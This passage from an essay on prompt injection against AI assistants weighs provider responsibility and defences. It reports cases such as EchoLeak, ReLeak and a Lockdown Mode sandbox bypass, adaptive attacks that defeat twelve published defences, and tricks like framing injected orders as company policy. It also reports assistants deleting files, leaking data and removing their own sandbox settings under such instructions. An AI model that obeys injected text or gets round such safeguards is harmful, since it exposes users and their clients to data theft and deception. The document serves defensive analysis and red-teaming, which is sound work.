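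Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that even a perfect separation of instructions from data would not be enough to prevent these attacks. In their example, an email asks for a travel refund and mentions that the department head has approved it. Even if the assistant correctly identifies the sender as the source of that claim, it may still be unable to determine whether the claim is true.

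The proof compares two situations. In one, the head approved the refund and the assistant should process it. In the other, an attacker invented the approval and the assistant should not. If the assistant has the same information in both, it must process the refund with the same probability, *p*, in both. Then *p* is its chance of carrying out the attack when the approval is fake, and 1 − *p* is its chance of blocking a genuine request. These add up to 1, so at least one is a half or more. An assistant that always responds the same way to the same information will be wrong every time in one of the two situations.

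The proof is valid, but it depends on the assistant having the same information in both cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say in an appendix that they have not shown that such a pair of situations exists in every deployment. Whether one exists depends on what the assistant can verify, what the attacker controls and which standard of appropriate conduct applies, which the theorem takes as given. If a trusted source can confirm the approval, the ambiguity disappears. They argue, plausibly but without proof, that this ambiguity will become more common as agents act on their own, because attackers can invent endless contexts and each way of checking covers only some of them.

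The proof applies to a human clerk with the same email and no telephone as much as to a language model. The provider can still choose *p*. If the assistant never pays a refund on the strength of an unverified claim, *p* is zero and this attack always fails, but genuine refunds have to wait until somebody checks them. The theorem therefore rules out combining complete safety with full convenience wherever nobody can check the claims. The provider still decides which to give up, and can decide differently for each kind of action. Letting an assistant act on unverified claims, and so accepting some successful attacks in exchange for convenience, may be reasonable for confirming a meeting and a terrible choice for sending out a client's tax documents.

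The paper's experiments illustrate the same choice. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian had one model write emails to attack an assistant whose user had asked it only to read mail. The attacking model could revise each email up to 15 times in three parallel attempts, and it got the assistant to send an email in 96.7% of 150 scenarios, against 0.67% for unrefined emails. The most common trick was to forge an earlier message from the user and quote it further down the thread. But the attacking model had seen the assistant's standing instructions, which told the assistant to send emails without asking the user. The paper lists asking the user as one remedy, but the experiment did not measure how many attacks this would have stopped.

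Other researchers have asked what a provider could prove to be safe. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) deals with agents that make a plan and then execute it, and it builds on designs that keep untrusted content away from the planning. It considers an agent secure if an injection reveals no more about the user's data than the attacker could learn from a reference version of the agent. A stricter rule, that nothing the attacker receives may depend on the user's data, would forbid even an ordinary email reply. The paper's criterion assumes the worst possible behaviour from the model, and researchers can check by proof whether a design meets it.

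At the accounting firm, an assistant of this kind would turn "summarise this morning's mail" into a plan to fetch the messages and summarise them. The attacker's passage could distort the summary, but it could not add a step that sends tax documents to a stranger. The same isolation would also stop the assistant from acting on a genuine approval in an email, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian object. Probably no method removes prompt injection from models that read untrusted text, but that is a weaker excuse for products, because a provider can build the product so that some of the worst effects cannot happen.

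### What the provider still controls

The opposing view is that a provider still has a duty regarding the choices it controls: what the assistant can read, what it can do, where it can send things, and whether to launch it.

Suppose an archive employs a clerk who obeys any letter that looks as if it came from the director, and no amount of training has cured him. The first time a forger walks off with a file, the archive can call it bad luck. If it then leaves him with the keys to every cabinet and free use of the outgoing post, the next theft is its own fault. The failure of training makes the archive more at fault, because it was a reason to lock some cabinets or have a colleague check the post. A provider that launches an inbox assistant today already knows that forged instructions can fool it, as the archive knew about its clerk after the first theft.

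OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes much the same argument. It describes a customer service worker who can hand out refunds and gift cards. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so ordinary software caps the refunds. OpenAI recommends that anyone building an agent ask what controls a human in the same job would have, and implement them.

Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) reports blunter guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals: "The model is never the control". They want separate software to refuse any tool call that the company has not specifically allowed, and a person to approve the actions with the largest consequences. They also recommend limiting an agent to the records its user may see,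 though that would not have helped the accounting firm, whose employee was entitled to open the tax documents. None of these measures needs a model that resists injection, so a provider cannot use the model's limits as an excuse for leaving them out.

Providers can also decline to launch. David C writes that a system may not be a good use for a language model if its security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. A provider can always hold a feature back, so the principle that nobody owes the impossible does not excuse a launch. Providers can also launch in stages. Anthropic has explained that its model's improved resistance to injection informed its decision to expand Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, from a research preview to a beta for all Max plan subscribers.

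A duty not to launch is hard to define. If it applied to every product with a residual risk, it would have ruled out email. David C's test also leaves open whose tolerance counts, since the accounting firm may accept a risk that falls mainly on its clients. The duty seems strongest where the harm is severe and permanent, where it falls on people who had no say, and where the provider cannot put a check in front of the dangerous action. It is much weaker for an assistant that only drafts replies, since the employee can read each draft before sending it.

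### Usefulness and informed choice

Providers can reply that each of these limits makes the product worse. UC Today's *Microsoft Closes Critical Copilot Attack Path* notes that Copilot's access to a whole organisation's data is both the core of its value and the reason an injection is so damaging. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) makes a similar point about the model, which is both useful and vulnerable because it follows instructions in ordinary language. Safeguards can also backfire. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian asked two versions of a model to summarise emails and report suspicious ones. The original flagged 89.8% of the injections, while the version trained to resist injection flagged only 54.6%.

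This is a good reply to anyone who demands complete isolation, but a poor one where the safeguard would barely inconvenience users. Microsoft could have stopped SearchLeak by requiring one extra keypress, and repairing the link filter in the EchoLeak case took away nothing that customers wanted. Some combinations of features may also be unjustifiable, however useful they are. Roy Paz, a researcher at the security firm LayerX, found that a calendar entry could lead Claude's desktop extensions to run code on the user's computer. "A calendar event should never be able to compromise an endpoint," he wrote, as quoted by The Decoder, an AI news site.

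Anthropic declined to fix this flaw because users had granted the permissions themselves. That reason has some merit, since adults may take risks with their own computers. But they have to understand the risk, and granting a permission is poor evidence that they do. TechRadar cites a Menlo survey in which 36% of consumers had given AI agents access to their email and 20% to financial accounts. Probably few of them had heard of prompt injection.

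OpenAI advises users to keep the agent logged out of websites where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and avoid broad requests, such as telling the agent to take whatever action is needed. This is sensible, but a narrow request can be dangerous too. In OpenAI's own example, a user asks only for a summary of unread emails, and the agent may then forward tax documents to an attacker. OpenAI's security chief has compared the situation to the computer viruses of the early 2000s and said that everyone should learn responsible usage, but Willison doubts that the average user ever learned to avoid viruses.

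Consent is a better defence when the user is a business that has received a full explanation and can change the settings. Even then, it covers only the business. Its employees may have had no say, and clients whose documents leak have usually never heard of the assistant.

### People are deceived too

Human assistants also fall for forged messages, and nobody thinks it wrong to employ them. OpenAI similarly compares prompt injection to scams, which nobody has fully solved either. The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* calls the comparison misleading because companies can train people to spot scams, but users cannot train away a technical flaw in a model. It argues that the comparison therefore shifts responsibility onto users.

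That objection is right about users, but the comparison doesn't have to favour the provider. An employer who knows that staff get fooled limits what one fooled employee can do, and OpenAI makes the same point with its refund example. The comparison fails on scale, because a forger usually has to deceive people one at a time, and what works on one secretary may not work on the next. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian took their best emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and tried them unchanged on three other models, where they worked between 63% and 93% of the time. A model can also obey white text on a white background, which a human secretary would not see.

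The social engineering label is a bigger problem when it is applied to the user instead of the model. The victim of an ordinary scam had some chance to notice it, however small. In EchoLeak, the attack deceived Microsoft's software, and the employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary work question. Even if she had opened the attacker's email, it would have looked like office guidance to her, so more care would not have helped.

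Other attacks do work by deceiving the user. Security Boulevard's *Google Gemini AI Flaw Could Lead to Gmail Compromise, Phishing* (2025) describes hidden text in an email that makes Gemini, Google's assistant, add a false security alert and a phone number to call to its summary. The usual advice to distrust strangers' emails may not help here because the alert seems to come from Google, though a careful user might look up the number before calling.

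Google took a similar position to Anthropic's on another attack, in which invisible characters in an email reach Gemini. According to TechRadar's *Google says it won't fix this potentially concerning Gemini security issue*, Google classed the problem as social engineering and left it to users. But users could not see the characters. BGR's *Google Has No Plans To Fix This Terrifying Gemini Security Vulnerability* reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the same attack, although Grok and DeepSeek did not. A provider can hardly call this flaw impossible to fix when three competing assistants resisted the attack.

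Users bear the most responsibility when they enter the hostile text themselves. A user who writes it to get around the provider's rules is misusing the product and is the attacker. A user who pastes in an article with a malicious last line, as in OpenAI's example, is harder to blame. He could have read the line, but people ask an assistant to summarize articles precisely because they have not read them. Some users do want the assistant to follow the instructions they paste, and the text may look the same either way. It is therefore sensible for the assistant to ask the user before following them, as OpenAI wants its models to do.

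The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found are even less a case of user error, because the user technically submits the prompt but the provider decides whether he ever sees it.

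## Which protective measures work, and how well

Providers can make prompt injections less likely to succeed by training the model to rank instructions, or by marking or filtering outside text. They can also limit the damage from attacks that do succeed, mostly through deterministic safeguards, which are limits that ordinary code enforces whatever the model generates. Persistent attackers have beaten nearly every published measure that only lowers the odds of success. Limits on damage hold up better, but they reduce usefulness more, and researchers keep finding gaps in them.

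### Training, marking and filtering

Training models to resist injections comes closest to fixing the underlying problem. When two messages conflict, OpenAI rewards its models for obeying the higher-ranking one. Other developers generate injections, by fixed recipes or automated search, and train the model to continue the user's task despite them. Users will notice little difference, though training can have side effects. For example, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's injection-resistant model was worse at reporting suspicious emails.

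Marking changes the prompt but not the model. In Spotlighting, the application puts special delimiters between trusted and untrusted text and tells the model which to follow. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the model reads it last. Both add almost no overhead, since they lengthen each prompt by only a few words.

A filter is a separate model, usually a small classifier trained on harmless text and known attacks. It checks the main model's inputs or outputs, and the application withholds whatever it flags. Providers can add a filter without changing the main model, but it will sometimes flag harmless text. Suppose the accounting firm's staff receive 2,000 outside emails a day and the filter wrongly flags one in a hundred. The application would then withhold twenty genuine messages from the assistant each day, though on most days there is probably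 no attack.

Some defenses instead test whether outside text has taken control of the model. Data Sentinel gives a model a secret word and asks it to repeat the word while ignoring the outside text. If the model fails, the application treats the text as an attack and rejects it. MELON runs the assistant once with the user's request and once with a harmless request for a summary. A tool call that appears in both runs, such as sending an email, probably came from the outside text, because the summary request gave no reason for it. The second run roughly doubles the computation.

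### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

All of these measures did well in their inventors' published tests, but most of those tests used a fixed list of known attacks or an automated attack not adjusted to the defence. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve defences, including those above, against adaptive attacks, which are designed with the defence in mind and revised until they work. The twelve covered both prompt injection and jailbreaking, and the injection results matter most here.

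In their search attack, a language model proposes variations on an injection, the tester scores how well each one worked, and the model revises the best. For other defences, they trained an attacking model by rewarding it for successful injections. They also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand.

On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents with tools, its fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two defenses, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, but a search attack succeeded against both more than 95% of the time. The search attack also raised the success rate against MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, from a reported 2% to 96%. Three filters, including Google's Model Armor, failed against more than 90% of attacks, and a fourth, PIGuard, failed against 71%.

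The traps did no better. Against Data Sentinel, the attacking model learned to redefine the task without openly overriding it. The user had asked only for the sentiment of each message, but the attacking model described the job as sorting messages into spam and normal, with sentiment as one of the clues. Data Sentinel failed in every case. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no knowledge of how MELON works. Once the attacker knew the method, the search soon found an injection with an instruction for any system producing a summary to ignore the injection. The suspicious tool call then appeared only in the run with the user's real request, and the success rate rose to 95%.

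People were better attackers than the software. On a subset of the tests, the search attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded every time. They produced 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting and 69 against MELON, but that doesn't mean MELON is the stronger defence, since the counts depend on how many people tried and for how long.

These figures assume a determined attacker working under favourable conditions. Nasr and colleagues gave the attacker ample computing power and, in the filter tests, the filter's confidence score after each attempt. Someone who emails an accounting firm gets no such feedback. But he can often subscribe to the same assistant, practise on his own mailbox and send the firm only the finished email, so the lack of feedback does little to protect the firm. The percentages can't be compared with one another, because each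 defence kept its own original test. They do show that a near-zero attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence works.

The researchers had some stake in the outcome, since five of them also co-wrote the paper on CaMeL, a different approach that doesn't rely on the model resisting attacks. But they checked the successful attacks by hand for scoring errors, and their employers, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, have little to gain from showing that the tested defences fail.

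### The same weakness in a live product

Late in 2026, a new set of attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, called ReLeak, suggested that the laboratory results carry over to products. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Cato AI Labs, which includes the team that found EchoLeak, had AI agents write and test malicious prompts against Copilot. This was in effect an adaptive attack, and Microsoft's injection protections failed to stop it.

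According to the Cato report quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot*, Copilot rejected a direct instruction in an email but followed the same demand when the email presented it as a routine business requirement. Nasr and colleagues' search attack had independently found much the same trick. One successful injection included a supposed company policy requiring staff to log each calendar change by deleting a certain file. Another presented the attacker's goal as a step the assistant had to complete before it could do what the user wanted.

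Repeating the user's request does not help against this trick, because the injection is worded as if it serves that request. Filters also work poorly, because some companies do have odd rules about logging calendar changes, and a filter that sees only the email cannot determine whether this firm has one. A filter strict enough to block such sentences would also block a lot of ordinary office mail.

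Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a limited part of a wider defence because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. But lowering an attack's odds of success protects a single mailbox much better than a whole customer base. If each email has a 1% chance of working and the attempts are independent, an attacker who emails 100 different firms has a 63% chance of at least one success.

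### Fewer privileges after reading outside text

David C's rule was that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Ordinary code can enforce a rough version of this rule. The application records when outside text enters the prompt, and from then on it refuses to carry out certain tool calls the model generates, such as sending mail to an address outside the firm.

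An even simpler version fixes the list of tools before the model reads anything. An assistant only needs to read the mailbox to summarise the morning's mail, so the application can switch off file search and sending for that request. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that tidies a user's files with two seemingly harmless commands, one to find files and one to move them. An injection could use these to find sensitive documents and put them on a public network drive. A short list of tools therefore protects the user only if each tool is narrow, such as a command that moves files only within one folder.

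How much the block inconveniences people depends on how they use the assistant. An employee who gets a summary and then, in the same conversation, asks the assistant to email it to a client would have to send the message herself or start a new conversation.

Under Meta's Agents Rule of Two, an unsupervised agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session. These properties resemble Willison's trifecta, but the third covers any change the agent can make as well as sending data out, so deleting a file counts.

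The inbox assistant could obey the rule by reading only internal mail, by having no access to the client files and the rest of the mailbox, or by being unable to send or change anything. Any of these limits would make it noticeably weaker as a product, so most providers would probably keep all three properties and ask the user to approve certain actions.

Product teams can apply the rule easily, but following it does not make an assistant safe. An attacker could use the description of a tiny transfer to make the Dutch bank's assistant mislead a customer, and showing a false message on the screen requires no outgoing request. The limit to "one session" also assumes that nothing carries over between sessions, so a provider has to count memories like those Rehberger planted in Copilot as outside text.

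### Planning before reading

A more ambitious approach separates the part of the system that decides what to do from the part that reads untrusted text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, who include researchers from IBM, Google and ETH Zurich, think it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They propose narrower agents, designed so that untrusted input cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects once the agent has read it.

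The paper describes six designs. In the strictest, the model only picks an action from a fixed list and never sees the result. A customer service bot, for example, might choose between linking to an order and pointing to the password settings. Because the model never reads the result, hostile text in it has no effect, but the model also can't do tasks that require reading, such as summarising a mailbox.

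In a second design, the model makes a plan before it reads any outside data. When the user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe, the model plans to read today's calendar and then email him. The application carries out exactly those steps. An injection in a calendar entry cannot add a step or change the recipient, though it can change what the email says.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe a version in which the model writes its plan as a short computer program. The program can call tools and pass outside text to other copies of a model that have no tools. Their example is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The program makes explicit where each piece of data comes from and where it goes, so ordinary software can track the data. An application could detect, for instance, that an email's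 recipient came from a stranger's message, and block the email or ask the user.

Willison had proposed an earlier form of this separation that uses two language models. One has the tools and never reads outside text, while the other, which the paper calls quarantined, reads outside text and has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts an address from an email, the first model receives only a label such as "VAR". It can tell the software to send a message to VAR without seeing what VAR contains, so the text in it cannot act as an instruction. Ordinary code substitutes the real address just before sending the message.

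A simpler arrangement suits bulk work, such as finding this month's invoices. The application gives each file to a separate copy of the model, which may answer only yes or no. A malicious file can still be wrongly counted as an invoice, but it cannot affect how the system treats the other files. The last of the six designs deletes the user's request from the prompt before the model writes its final answer, which limits the harm from text that a user pasted in without reading.

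Beurer-Kellner and colleagues argue for these designs but do not test them. The argument is strong as far as it goes, because it depends on what the surrounding code permits and not on how often the model is fooled. But it does not rule out every attack. In one of their examples, the user asks an email and calendar assistant, much like the accounting firm's, to reply to an email with the information the sender wants, so the plan includes both searching the mailbox and sending a reply. If the sender is an attacker, a hidden passage can still influence what the assistant searches for and make it encode the findings in invisible characters in the reply. The quarantined model has a similar weakness, since it may hold private data while it drafts a message, and the draft may contain instructions aimed at the user's colleagues.

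They argue that planning first would make an email assistant only slightly less useful, because a stranger's text should rarely determine which actions it takes. This seems right for summaries and scheduling. It is more doubtful for the requests that make such a product attractive, like "deal with whatever the clients need this morning", because the assistant can't plan its actions until it has read the mail. The loss of usefulness is clearer in another of their examples, an agent that answers questions from a database. If the model may not read the query results, it cannot judge whether they answer the question and try again if they don't.

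### Closing the exits: ReLeak

When someone reports data theft, vendors usually close the channel the data left through. This works only if they find every channel that data could leave through, and ReLeak is the best illustration so far of how hard that is.

After EchoLeak, Microsoft still relied partly on its Content Security Policy, a list of domains the browser may contact. The browser enforced the list correctly, but in one of the ReLeak attacks, Copilot put confidential text into an image address that went through Bing, which the policy allowed, and Bing's servers then contacted the attacker. Infosecurity Magazine and Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* both name Bing as the relay, while TechRadar names Teams. Either way, the policy restricted only the browser, and Microsoft's own servers could fetch any address they received. EchoLeak had already used Teams in this way, and SearchLeak had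 used Bing.

In another attack, which used no image, Copilot created a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with the stolen text in its address, and saved it to the company's cloud storage. A background service that processes new files then visited the link. According to Punto Informatico, this could happen even after the conversation had ended, so an employee watching the chat would have seen nothing wrong.

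The remaining attack went through the code interpreter, an isolated environment in which Copilot runs programs. According to Microsoft's documentation, this environment blocked outgoing traffic. TechRadar reports that the block depended on settings that routed programs' requests through an intermediary. The researchers had Copilot delete those settings, and its code then connected directly to the internet. A safeguard is not really deterministic if the model can remove it, even if it consists of ordinary software.

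None of the attacks required the employee to open the email, click on anything or approve an action. Cato Networks reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August 2026, and Microsoft fixed them between 17 September and 15 November. Cato knew of no affected customers. It also complained that Microsoft had made too little progress since EchoLeak. Cato sells security products and has a commercial interest in saying so, but the repeated use of Microsoft's own services as relays supports the complaint.

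Closing exits like these makes more lasting progress than improving filters, provided new exits don't appear faster than the provider can close them. If somebody finds a wording that passes a filter, the provider can add it to the training data, but another wording will get through. Once the provider stops Bing relaying requests, however, that exit stays closed unless someone reopens it by mistake. Each new ability tends to bring new exits, and these may differ across a company's products. Embrace The Red found that the rules on outside content varied between the Microsoft applications in which Copilot runs.

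The provider of an inbox assistant could go further and block every request to an outside address that the model has composed, whether the request comes from the browser, a file scanner or a program. Users would lose outside pictures, link previews and live data in the answers, but most people who only want their mail summarised could probably do without them.

### Asking the user

Many providers have the assistant ask for confirmation before it takes a consequential action. This is little trouble for a user who is at a screen and has asked for the action anyway. Someone who requested a reply to a client will hardly object to reading it before it goes out. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that confirmation is considerably harder by voice, such as when the user is talking to a smartwatch.

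Confirmation works less well when users are asked too often. Tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and if each command needed separate approval, users who are not computer experts would be confirming instructions they don't understand. Exempting email within the firm would reduce the number of requests without letting those messages carry data outside, but it would also let an attacker use the assistant to deceive colleagues. The assistant could, for example, ask a colleague to approve a payment or ignore a security alert, and the request would be more credible because it came from inside the firm.

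Some attacks also get past users who read carefully before confirming. Text hidden in invisible characters does not show up in the draft, so the application has to remove or display such characters before it asks for confirmation. Users can also approve only the actions the application asks them about. In the ReLeak attacks, Copilot sent data out without asking the victim, and people would not normally think that loading a picture needs permission. Confirmation is therefore a good last check on emails, payments and deletions, but it does little against leaks that happen when the application displays an answer or processes a file.

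### Restricted modes: OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI has combined several of these limits in Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting. It first offered the setting on 13 February 2026 to organisations on its enterprise, education and healthcare plans, and on 4 June it began extending it to personal accounts, including free ones.

OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that Lockdown Mode switches off functions that an attacker could use to send data out. ChatGPT can browse only saved copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. The mode disables Deep Research, which ShadowLeak exploited, and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT acts on websites for the user. ChatGPT also cannot download files for analysis or show images in ordinary answers. On personal accounts, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of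 ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks* (2026), it can use data already synchronised from a connected service but cannot query the service live or change anything there.

That is a serious drawback for anyone who wants an assistant to do things. OpenAI said in February that most users did not need the mode, which it had designed for people such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations. By June it was describing the intended users as people and organisations that handle sensitive data, which clearly includes an accounting firm.

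Willison (2026) welcomed the mode because its limits are deterministic and do not depend on the judgement of an AI system that an attacker could subvert. He also concluded that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect users against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI would presumably answer that the default is a reasonable compromise for most people, but it has conceded part of the point by labelling certain network functions "Elevated Risk" and saying that the industry has not yet fully addressed their dangers. Technical evidence cannot settle whether offering an optional mode shifts responsibility to users who leave it off, because that is a question about how to divide losses.

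OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* help page says that the mode does not guarantee protection against data theft. An injection in an uploaded file can still produce a false answer, and the mode does not change ChatGPT's memory or the network access of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In company-managed workspaces, the mode does not automatically disable every connected app, so the administrator has to choose which apps and actions to allow. OpenAI advises administrators against enabling apps they do not trust and against letting trusted apps make changes that an attacker might be able to see. For example, if the assistant can write to a shared page that the attacker can read, it can leak data through that page.

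Alexey Bukhteyev of the security firm Check Point also found a vulnerability in the mode, in the preview that ChatGPT shows when a user asks it to write a web page. OpenAI ran the preview in a sandbox, a sealed-off area of the browser that limits what the page can do, and had disabled the page's function for opening new windows. But the sandbox's permissions still allowed pop-up windows to open outside it. According to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, Bukhteyev's team put a second frame inside the page, where the function still worked. The window it opened was free of the sandbox's restrictions, and its contents could communicate with an attacker's server.

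The attack could start from a malicious prompt, a shared chat or a custom version of ChatGPT built by the attacker, according to the researchers quoted by TechRadar. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* describes the attack with a custom version. If a victim chatted with it in ChatGPT Classic, the older desktop program, the attacker could get the messages without the victim clicking anything or seeing any sign of it. The attacker could also display a fake update or login page, but could install malware this way only if the victim clicked the download link. OpenAI removed the two permissions responsible on 18 September 2026, and Check Point confirmed that its technique no longer worked.

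Bukhteyev's bypass exploited an ordinary bug in how a web page was displayed, much like the bugs behind EchoLeak, and OpenAI could fix it on its own servers. Restricted modes can still help, since Lockdown Mode blocked attacks that depended on live browsing or Deep Research. But it could block only the routes for leaking data that OpenAI had identified, and OpenAI had missed one.

Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) described an earlier, similar flaw in ChatGPT: a path from its supposedly isolated code environment to the public internet, which a single malicious prompt could use to leak messages and uploaded files. The Hacker News (2026) reported that OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February, a week after it introduced Lockdown Mode, and that nobody had found evidence of malicious use. Including the assistant affected by ReLeak, two major assistants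 have had code environments that let data out when they should have been closed. Providers should probably test that their sandboxes block traffic rather than rely on the documentation.

### Logs

Logging does not prevent attacks by itself, but it helps detect attacks that other measures have stopped, such as a run of refused tool calls, and establish afterwards whose data leaked. OpenAI offers some business customers records of which apps ChatGPT used and what data it shared with each. Lockdown Mode does not add to these records, and how long they are kept depends partly on the workspace's settings.

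Logging tends to miss the same things that blocking misses. In the ReLeak attack, a log of the model's tool calls would show the creation of a document, but not the later request from a background service that carried the data out. To trace the leak, the provider would have to link the tool-call log to the service's own records. The business customer can hardly do this, because the service belongs to the provider. Useful logs also contain private information, including what employees asked and which client files the assistant opened, so the customer has another sensitive collection to protect.

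### The measures applied to the inbox assistant

No single measure would have made the accounting firm's assistant safe, and some measures overlap. Filters and training reduce the number of attacks that the other safeguards have to contain.

| Measure | Attack it stops | What remains | Cost in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to rank instructions | Plain orders hidden in an email | Orders that look like office routine | Little that the user notices |
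| Marking outside text | Crude, ready-made injections | Most attacks that someone has refined | A few extra words in each prompt |
| Filter on incoming mail | Known attacks, and one text sent to many firms | Wording that passes for ordinary mail | The assistant ignores some genuine messages |
| No mail to outside addresses after reading outside mail | Emailing client files to a stranger | False summaries, misleading mail to colleagues, other exits | The employee sends some messages by hand |
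| Fixed plan before reading | Extra steps, such as a search for tax documents during a summary | Altered content, and replies that the attacker has steered | The assistant cannot act on what it finds in the mail |
| Separate model without tools to read the mail | Direct control of the tools by a stranger's text | Tampered drafts and summaries | Some open-ended requests fail |
| No requests to outside addresses from images, files or code | Silent theft of the EchoLeak and ReLeak type | Relays that nobody has found yet | No outside pictures, link previews or live data |
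| User confirmation | Visible emails to the wrong person | Hidden characters, hasty approvals, leaks that involve no visible action | Interruptions, especially by voice |
| Restricted mode | Most theft through web requests | False answers, apps the firm has allowed, unknown exits | No live browsing or agent functions |
| Logging | None directly, but it can reveal repeated attempts | Damage done before anyone looks | Sensitive records to store and review |

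## Testing an AI feature before launch

The measures in the table overlap and leave gaps. To find the gaps that remain after combining them, a provider has to attack its own product, a practice known as red-teaming. The result depends heavily on who attacks, how many attempts they get and what counts as success, so a provider can run a test in good faith and still learn very little.

### What an adequate test includes

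The provider first needs a threat model, a statement of who might attack, what they control and what they want. For the inbox assistant, the attacker is a stranger who can email the staff as often as he likes but can't see the assistant's answers. He may want client files, a payment or a misleading summary. He can also practise attacks on his own account with the assistant, and a provider that forgets this will test against a much weaker attacker than the accounting firm will face.

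The testers should attack the finished product. Pasting hostile text straight into the language model shows how often the model follows the instructions in it, but doesn't test the link filter that failed in EchoLeak or the background service that leaked data in ReLeak. A better test sends real emails to an imaginary firm with imaginary clients, runs the assistant with its normal tools and default settings, and records every outgoing request as well as what appears in the chat. Testing the whole product matters even more if the email company licenses its model from someone else, because the model developer's published scores can help the company choose a model but don't cover the company's own code.

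Both people and software should attack the feature, using knowledge of how its defences work. Software can try thousands of variations with little effort. Anthropic finds that human researchers are consistently better at discovering creative attacks, which fits the competition in which people beat Nasr and colleagues' search program. But OpenAI reports that its automated attacker found strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming or in outside reports. Together, these findings are a good reason to use both. Some of the attacks should also be new to the model, because developers train models on attacks that worked before, and a model that resists those may only have learned to recognise them.

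The provider should state the attempt budget, the number of tries each attacker gets, and decide before the test which results would stop the launch. If it decides afterwards, with a launch date already announced, almost any result can look acceptable. The threshold should also depend on the harm. A few misleading summaries in a thousand might be tolerable, but a single verified case of the assistant emailing out tax documents is probably enough reason to delay the launch until the provider has closed that route.

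Finally, the provider has to test again after each significant change, such as a new tool, a new permitted domain or a new model. Models change often. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), had released Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 by 9 November. An email company that always used the newest version would have had to repeat its tests twice in five months.

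### What a one per cent success rate means

An attacker who emails 100 firms has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, even if each attempt has only a 1% chance. This assumes that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. The chance that all 100 fail is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success reaches 50% after 69 attempts and 95% after 299.

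A provider can use the same arithmetic to set its threshold. To keep the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds below 5%, the success rate per attempt has to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000. To show this with 95% confidence, the provider would have to run nearly 6,000 attacks without a single success.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be far off. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If attempts were independent, the success rate would be 38% after ten, which is close to the measured rate, but over 99% after a hundred, which is much too high.

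The most likely explanation is that some targets are much harder to attack than others. For example, two assistants tested on the same 100 scenarios could both have a 1% attack success rate, the first because 1% of attacks succeed in every scenario, and the second because every attack succeeds in one scenario and none succeed in the other 99. An attacker who makes 100 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once against the first assistant and a 1% chance against the second.

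That doesn't make the second assistant safer. A competent attacker practises until he finds the weak scenario and then uses it on every user, so he succeeds every time. The independence formula overestimates the risk from an attacker who repeats the same attack against a hard target, and underestimates it from one who learns from failure. A provider should therefore publish the results for each scenario along with the average.

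Attempts against different customers are linked too, since they all use the same assistant. If 10,000 people each receive a malicious email with an independent 1% chance of working, about 100 of them will become victims. If the email instead has a 1% chance of working on everybody and a 99% chance of working on nobody, the expected number of victims is still 100, but the provider faces a small chance of 10,000 victims at once. The true risk is probably somewhere in between. Zou's *Current State of AI Agent Security* reports that between 15% and 50% of attacks also worked on other models, and an attack should transfer more easily between two copies of the same product. The link also helps the provider, because if it notices the first victim, it can block the same email for everyone else.

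### The two browser launches

A browser agent reads whatever page the user visits and can act on sites where the user is logged in. Anthropic and OpenAI each launched one in 2025 and published very different kinds of evidence about its safety.

Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, from August 2025, reports results for 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. Attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the new safeguards and 11.2% with them. In one successful attack, an email claimed that the user's messages had to be deleted for security reasons, and Claude deleted them without asking. Anthropic ran these tests in an autonomous mode, though Claude normally asked before high-risk actions. This was sensible, since people sometimes approve things without reading them. The safeguards did better on a separate set of four attack types specific to browsers, such as form fields that a human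 can't see, where they cut the rate from 35.7% to zero.

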